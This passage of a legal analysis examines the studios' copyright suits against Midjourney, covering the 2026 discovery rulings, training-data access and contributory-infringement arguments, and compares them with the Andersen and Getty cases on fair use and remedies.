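Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. Judge John Kronstadt of the Central District of California is hearing the suits together. The studios accuse Midjourney of copying their works for training, but Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) explains that they put more emphasis on the images it generates for users. The characters at issue include Darth Vader, Yoda, Bart Simpson, Superman and Bugs Bunny.

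In the first complaint, Disney and Universal place pictures generated by Midjourney next to their own characters, according to the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future?* (Yang, 2025). Midjourney charges subscribers between $10 and $120 a month and promotes itself with a public page of users' pictures. Before suing, the studios asked it to reject certain prompts or screen the results. They say it refused, although it already blocks violence and nudity. Judge Alsup, by contrast, assumed in his ruling for Anthropic that the company's filters had kept infringing text from users.

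Midjourney replied in August 2025 that its model uses patterns and techniques learned from training material, as any artist does, and does not regurgitate it. It also said that it can't police tens of millions of users and depends on copyright owners to report infringing pictures. According to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, Midjourney argues that learning statistical relationships from billions of public pictures is transformative and leaves no copies in the model.

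Its argument about reports from owners resembles the legal protection for websites that host users' uploads. The lawyers Bloomberg Government interviewed disagreed about whether that protection covers a company whose own model makes the picture. One of them suggested that a generated picture may be only a draft, and that nobody infringes until they are "done painting". That defense is weak in California, where the Ninth Circuit held in *Sega* that intermediate copies can infringe.

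#### The June 2026 ruling on evidence

Midjourney asked the court to make the studios hand over documents about how they develop and use generative AI. It also wanted every prompt they had tried while preparing their complaints, and the results. It argued that a studio that trains or uses similar models concedes that such models produce something new and useful.

Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin rejected most of Midjourney's request on June 15, 2026. He relied on *Warhol*'s statement that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another, and held that the first fair-use factor concerns the defendant's use. In *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) objects that a studio training a similar model would have the same purpose as Midjourney and would merely be a different user. She has a point, but the studios' behavior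 would still not show whether the law allows the studios or Midjourney to copy other people's works.

Richlin took a narrow view of which evidence is relevant to market harm. He considered what the studios lose and whether Midjourney's use could destroy demand for their works to be the relevant questions, and their employees' internal use of AI would answer neither. But he ordered the studios to produce documents showing whether they had approved AI-generated pictures or videos of their characters for consumers, because those documents are relevant to the market.

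Such documents could help either side. If Disney has licensed a service that lets fans generate pictures of its characters, it can argue that Midjourney competes with that service. Midjourney might use the same documents to argue that generated pictures increase interest in the characters, or that demand for licensed pictures has held up. But such a license covers showing the characters to the public, so it would not establish what permission to train on films is worth.

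Richlin let the studios withhold the prompts they had tried but not used in their complaints, because those prompts would reveal their lawyers' thinking. Tushnet worries that this makes it harder to learn how much effort it takes to get an infringing picture from the model. The parties were, however, finalizing a method for sampling Midjourney subscribers' prompts, tens of millions of which were associated with the studios' works. Such a sample could be better evidence than the lawyers' experiments, because it would show what paying customers asked for.

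Midjourney asked for review of the ruling on June 29. It argued that if the studios themselves scrape the web to train models, this would be "powerful evidence" that their industry considers the practice fair (Grant, 2026, *Midjourney strikes back*). Richlin had already observed that courts don't accept "everybody else is doing it" as a defense to infringement.

#### Access to the training data and the next ruling

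On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Richlin approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The copy must include captions, and a named person must swear that Midjourney left nothing out, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). The studios will be able to search it for stills from their films and compare them with the models' output.

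The next significant ruling may concern Midjourney's responsibility for its users. In March 2026, the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement in a case involving Cox. Midjourney cited that decision in July when it asked Kronstadt to rule in its favor on the studios' contributory infringement claim. PayAuthors reported in October that he had not yet ruled. According to Law360, the studios answer that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. Even if Midjourney wins this motion, the studios can still argue that Midjourney itself makes the infringing pictures and that its training copies were not fair use.

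### Comparing the three records

Each group of owners has a different kind of evidence:

| | *Andersen* | *Getty* | Studios v. Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Comics, illustrations and paintings | 25,647 registered photographs | Films, series and their characters |
| Outputs | Pictures in the artists' styles | Similar photographs and distorted watermarks | Recognizable characters |
| Likely evidence of market harm | Prompts with artists' names, lost commissions | AI licenses, a competing generator, lost sales | Subscribers' pictures of characters |
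| Main difficulty | Copyright doesn't protect style | Linking lost sales to the copying | Connecting infringing outputs to the training |
| Next date | Expert reports December 8, 2026; hearing September 29, 2027 | Hearing July 13, 2027 | Ruling pending on contributory infringement |

Neither side has moved for summary judgment in *Andersen* or *Getty*, but their arguments so far suggest which precedents they will use.

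*Bartz* is the most natural precedent for the developers in all three suits. Stability AI describes its training as learning statistical patterns, which closely matches the training that Alsup found transformative. Midjourney compares its model to an artist, much as Alsup compared Claude to a person who reads. Copyright owners will cite *Warhol* in response and argue that the companies copied pictures to sell pictures. The Copyright Alliance has already argued, in a brief in the OpenAI litigation, that defendants are wrong to rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

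*Bartz* helps the developers most against the artists. If most of the generated pictures resemble the artists' work only in style, the artists have to persuade Orrick that competition from new pictures counts as harm. Chhabria's discussion of dilution supports them, but it doesn't bind Orrick, and the Justice Department has argued against it. The developers can also cite *Sega*, in which the Ninth Circuit welcomed competition from independently written games.

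Against Getty, Stability AI can cite *Tresóna* on license fees. Getty's best Ninth Circuit authority is probably *VHT v. Zillow*, in which the court accepted harm to a licensing market that was only beginning to develop. Getty's market is far more established. To use that advantage, Getty first has to convince Thompson that making an image generator is not very transformative. For that, it can cite *Ross*, in which the court reached that view about a commercial AI product.

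The studios rely less on a new legal theory. In *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, the Ninth Circuit rejected a fair use defense for a book that combined Dr. Seuss's drawings with *Star Trek*. The court found that putting familiar material in a new setting did not make the book transformative, and that the book threatened the owner's market for licensed adaptations. A Midjourney subscriber who asks for Yoda in a kitchen does something similar. Midjourney can try to distinguish the case because ComicMix made one book, while Midjourney offers a tool with many lawful uses, most of which don't involve a studio's characters.

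### One training run, different results

Suppose a company trains a model on a billion pictures, including an illustrator's fantasy cover, a stock photograph of an office meeting and a still of Darth Vader. The training program processes all three the same way. The released model can draw Vader on request, but it produces nothing recognizable from the cover or the photograph.

The illustrator may lose her suit if her judge treats training as the use to be assessed and refuses to count competition from new pictures as market harm. Another judge could accept market dilution as a harm and let her case go to trial. The stock agency might have figures showing that advertisers stopped buying its pictures of office meetings, which would give it a better chance than the illustrator even before the same judge. The studio could show that subscribers pay for pictures of Vader, which it has the exclusive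 right to make or license. A judge who considers those pictures could find that copying the film for training was unfair but copying the other two works was fair.

The same training can be fair use of one work and unfair use of another, though the developer could object that it trained the model only once, for one purpose. It copied three works with three owners, and the fourth factor refers to the market for "the copyrighted work". The illustrator therefore can't rely on the studio's lost sales, and the lack of harm to the illustrator doesn't count against the studio's claim.

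A judge could avoid the apparent conflict by separating training from output, as Alsup did. Training on all three works would then be fair use, and the developer would be liable to the studio only for the pictures of Vader. Developers would much prefer this result because filters could prevent most future liability. The illustrator would get nothing, but the studio would still get damages and perhaps an order requiring filters, which is close to what Disney and Universal asked Midjourney for before they sued.

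The result of one suit might also affect another. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed trial judges to stop a defendant from rearguing an issue it had already fully contested and lost against someone else. If Getty wins a final ruling that training Stable Diffusion was not transformative, the artists could ask Orrick to hold Stability AI to that ruling. A win for Stability AI would not bind the artists, who had no chance to argue Getty's case. This effect is limited because Getty's trial comes after Orrick's hearing, and because findings about Getty's photographs would not settle what happened to the market for paintings.

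A copyright owner who wins could seek a remedy that affects the whole model, even if training on everyone else's works was fair use. Getty wants the court to order the destruction of every version of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI trained on Getty's pictures without permission. The statute lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies but doesn't require it, and the judge might decide that damages are enough because Getty's photographs are a small part of the training set. Stability AI has already published the weights, so destroying its own files would not remove the copies on other people's computers.
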